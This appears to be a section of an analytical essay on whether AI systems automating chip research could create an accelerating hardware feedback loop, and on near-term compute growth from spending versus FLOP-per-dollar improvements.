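### AI systems that do chip research

Recent forecasts also consider AI systems that take over the research. Davidson and colleagues describe a chip-technology feedback loop in which AI systems design better chips, which run more capable AI systems and more copies of them, and those systems design the next chips. The loop covers the intellectual work at companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Davidson and colleagues treat building more chip factories as a separate loop.

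Whether such a loop speeds up depends on r. If r is 2, doubling the research effort quadruples FLOP per dollar. The same money then runs four times as many AI researchers, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles FLOP per dollar, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

Davidson and colleagues start from the historical figure of about five doublings. They lower it because AI systems would supply only the intellectual part of research, not the laboratory equipment, and because chips are getting closer to physical limits. They still think the value is likely above 1, and they estimate a roughly 65 percent chance that the chip-technology loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. Including a similar loop in AI software raises the chance to about 75 percent. These estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

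Outside contributions alone would hardly change this conclusion, because they would have to account for 81 percent of past growth to bring r down from 5.2 to 1. They could matter in combination with the other reductions. If half of the growth came from outside, r would be 2.6. If intellectual work then contributed 35 percent of the effect of research, with equipment and experiments contributing the rest, r for AI researchers would be about 0.9, and progress would slow down.

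Delays also limit the loop. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as already exist takes about 12 months. Improvements to lithography machines take longer, since ASML has to build the machines and chipmakers have to install them. Basic materials science can be slower still. Davidson and colleagues argue that these slow parts will not hold back the rest, because chip design and ASML's research contribute more to progress than basic materials science.

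Dally's breakdown supports them on design, since he attributes far more of Nvidia's past gains to design than to manufacturing. But much of the gain from design came from number formats and complex instructions, where little room for improvement remains. If future gains have to come from manufacturing, the speed of the loop will depend on how fast factories and lithography machines can be built.

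*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how two earlier forecasting models represent automation. Davidson's full model and GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, both divide software and hardware research into many tasks. They estimate how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20 percent of the tasks to automating all of them. The research input depends on the share of tasks automated and on the computing power available for experiments and for running the AI workers.

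In this kind of model, automation has a modest effect at first and a large one only when few tasks remain for people. If AI systems take over a fifth of chip research tasks and the researchers move to the rest, each remaining task gets 25 percent more people (100/80 = 1.25). Growth in FLOP per dollar would initially rise from 28 to 35 percent a year, or to 31.5 percent if half of the original growth comes from outside chip research.

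At that point the results can become hard to believe. In the updated run of Davidson's model in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, hardware efficiency rises about 10,000-fold in the two years around full automation. That is a doubling every 55 days, and 100 times the improvement Davidson and colleagues think the current paradigm allows. It is also hard to reconcile with their estimate that replacing the stock of chips takes 12 months. The run shows how an equation behaves when its research input grows extremely fast, but it is weak evidence about what factories could produce.

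GATE has also not been tested much against data. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* calls it the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation that the institute knows of, and lists calibration with real-world data as further work. In GATE, the economy can reinvest more than a fifth of its yearly output in AI, so a small error in the returns to hardware research could change the forecast a great deal.

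### Spending and chip output in the near term

For the next few years, the size of training runs depends mostly on spending. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* estimates that companies spend about 2.5 times as much on training each year, while hardware becomes 35 to 60 percent more cost-effective. Expressed as continuously compounded rates, these are 92 percent a year for spending and 30 to 47 percent for hardware, so hardware accounts for between a quarter and a third of the combined growth. Together, they would multiply training compute by 3.4 to 4.0 each year, slightly less than the four- to fivefold growth that the same source gives. Longer training runs probably explain the difference.

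A moderate error in the hardware growth rate therefore has little effect on a short-term forecast. If FLOP per dollar grows 28 percent a year instead of 40, a three-year forecast will be too high by a factor of 1.4, compared with a factor of 4 if spending grows half as fast as expected.

Worldwide spending can buy only as many chips as factories produce, so Davidson treats that spending as the number of chips made, and FLOP per dollar as the performance of each chip. He guesses that chip output could grow about 22 percent a year if the world did its best to expand it. For comparison, TSMC's revenue grew 14 percent a year from 2011 to 2021, and munitions production in the Second World War mostly grew 20 to 45 percent a year. Chip factories take two to five years to build, and their supply chains are more complicated than those for munitions.

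When spending on chips grows faster than chip output, prices rise. If buyers spend twice as much but manufacturers deliver only 50 percent more chips of the same quality, each chip costs a third more and FLOP per dollar falls by 25 percent. Total computing power rises by 50 percent, but a forecaster who assumed that spending would double and FLOP per dollar would stay constant would expect it to double.

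The largest training run can grow faster than chip output for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips. Davidson estimates that this share grew tenfold every 18 months between 2012 and 2018. He thinks a single run could realistically use about 10 percent of the world's computing power. In 2022, he expected that by 2030 there would be room for only another 10- to 100-fold increase in the share. Once the share reaches its maximum, growth in the largest run depends on chip output and chip performance.

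Spending will eventually slow down too. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* forecasts that the current pace will last only until around 2030. After that, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on datacenters for the next generation of models, and about as much again to offer those models to customers. The next table shows how long a tenfold increase in training compute would take under different assumptions. The 34 percent is the measured rate for 16-bit FLOP per dollar, and the last two rows use the eventual rates for a research boom.

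| Situation | Growth of spending | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Time to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 92% | 34% | 1.8 years |
| Spending limited by chip output | 22% | 34% | 4.1 years |
| Flat spending | 0% | 34% | 6.8 years |
| Research boom, no outside share | 22% | 88% | 2.1 years |
| Research boom, half from outside | 22% | 58% | 2.9 years |

If spending stays flat, all further growth in compute comes from better hardware, so the forecast depends on what drives hardware progress. But flat spending would also affect that progress, because chip sales fund chip research. With an r of 5.2, freezing the industry's research budget would reduce growth in FLOP per dollar from 28 to 18 percent a year after ten years. If half of past growth came from sources outside that research, and their contribution continued, growth would fall only to 23 percent. Weaker demand could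 hide the slowdown for a few years by forcing sellers to cut prices and accept lower profit margins.
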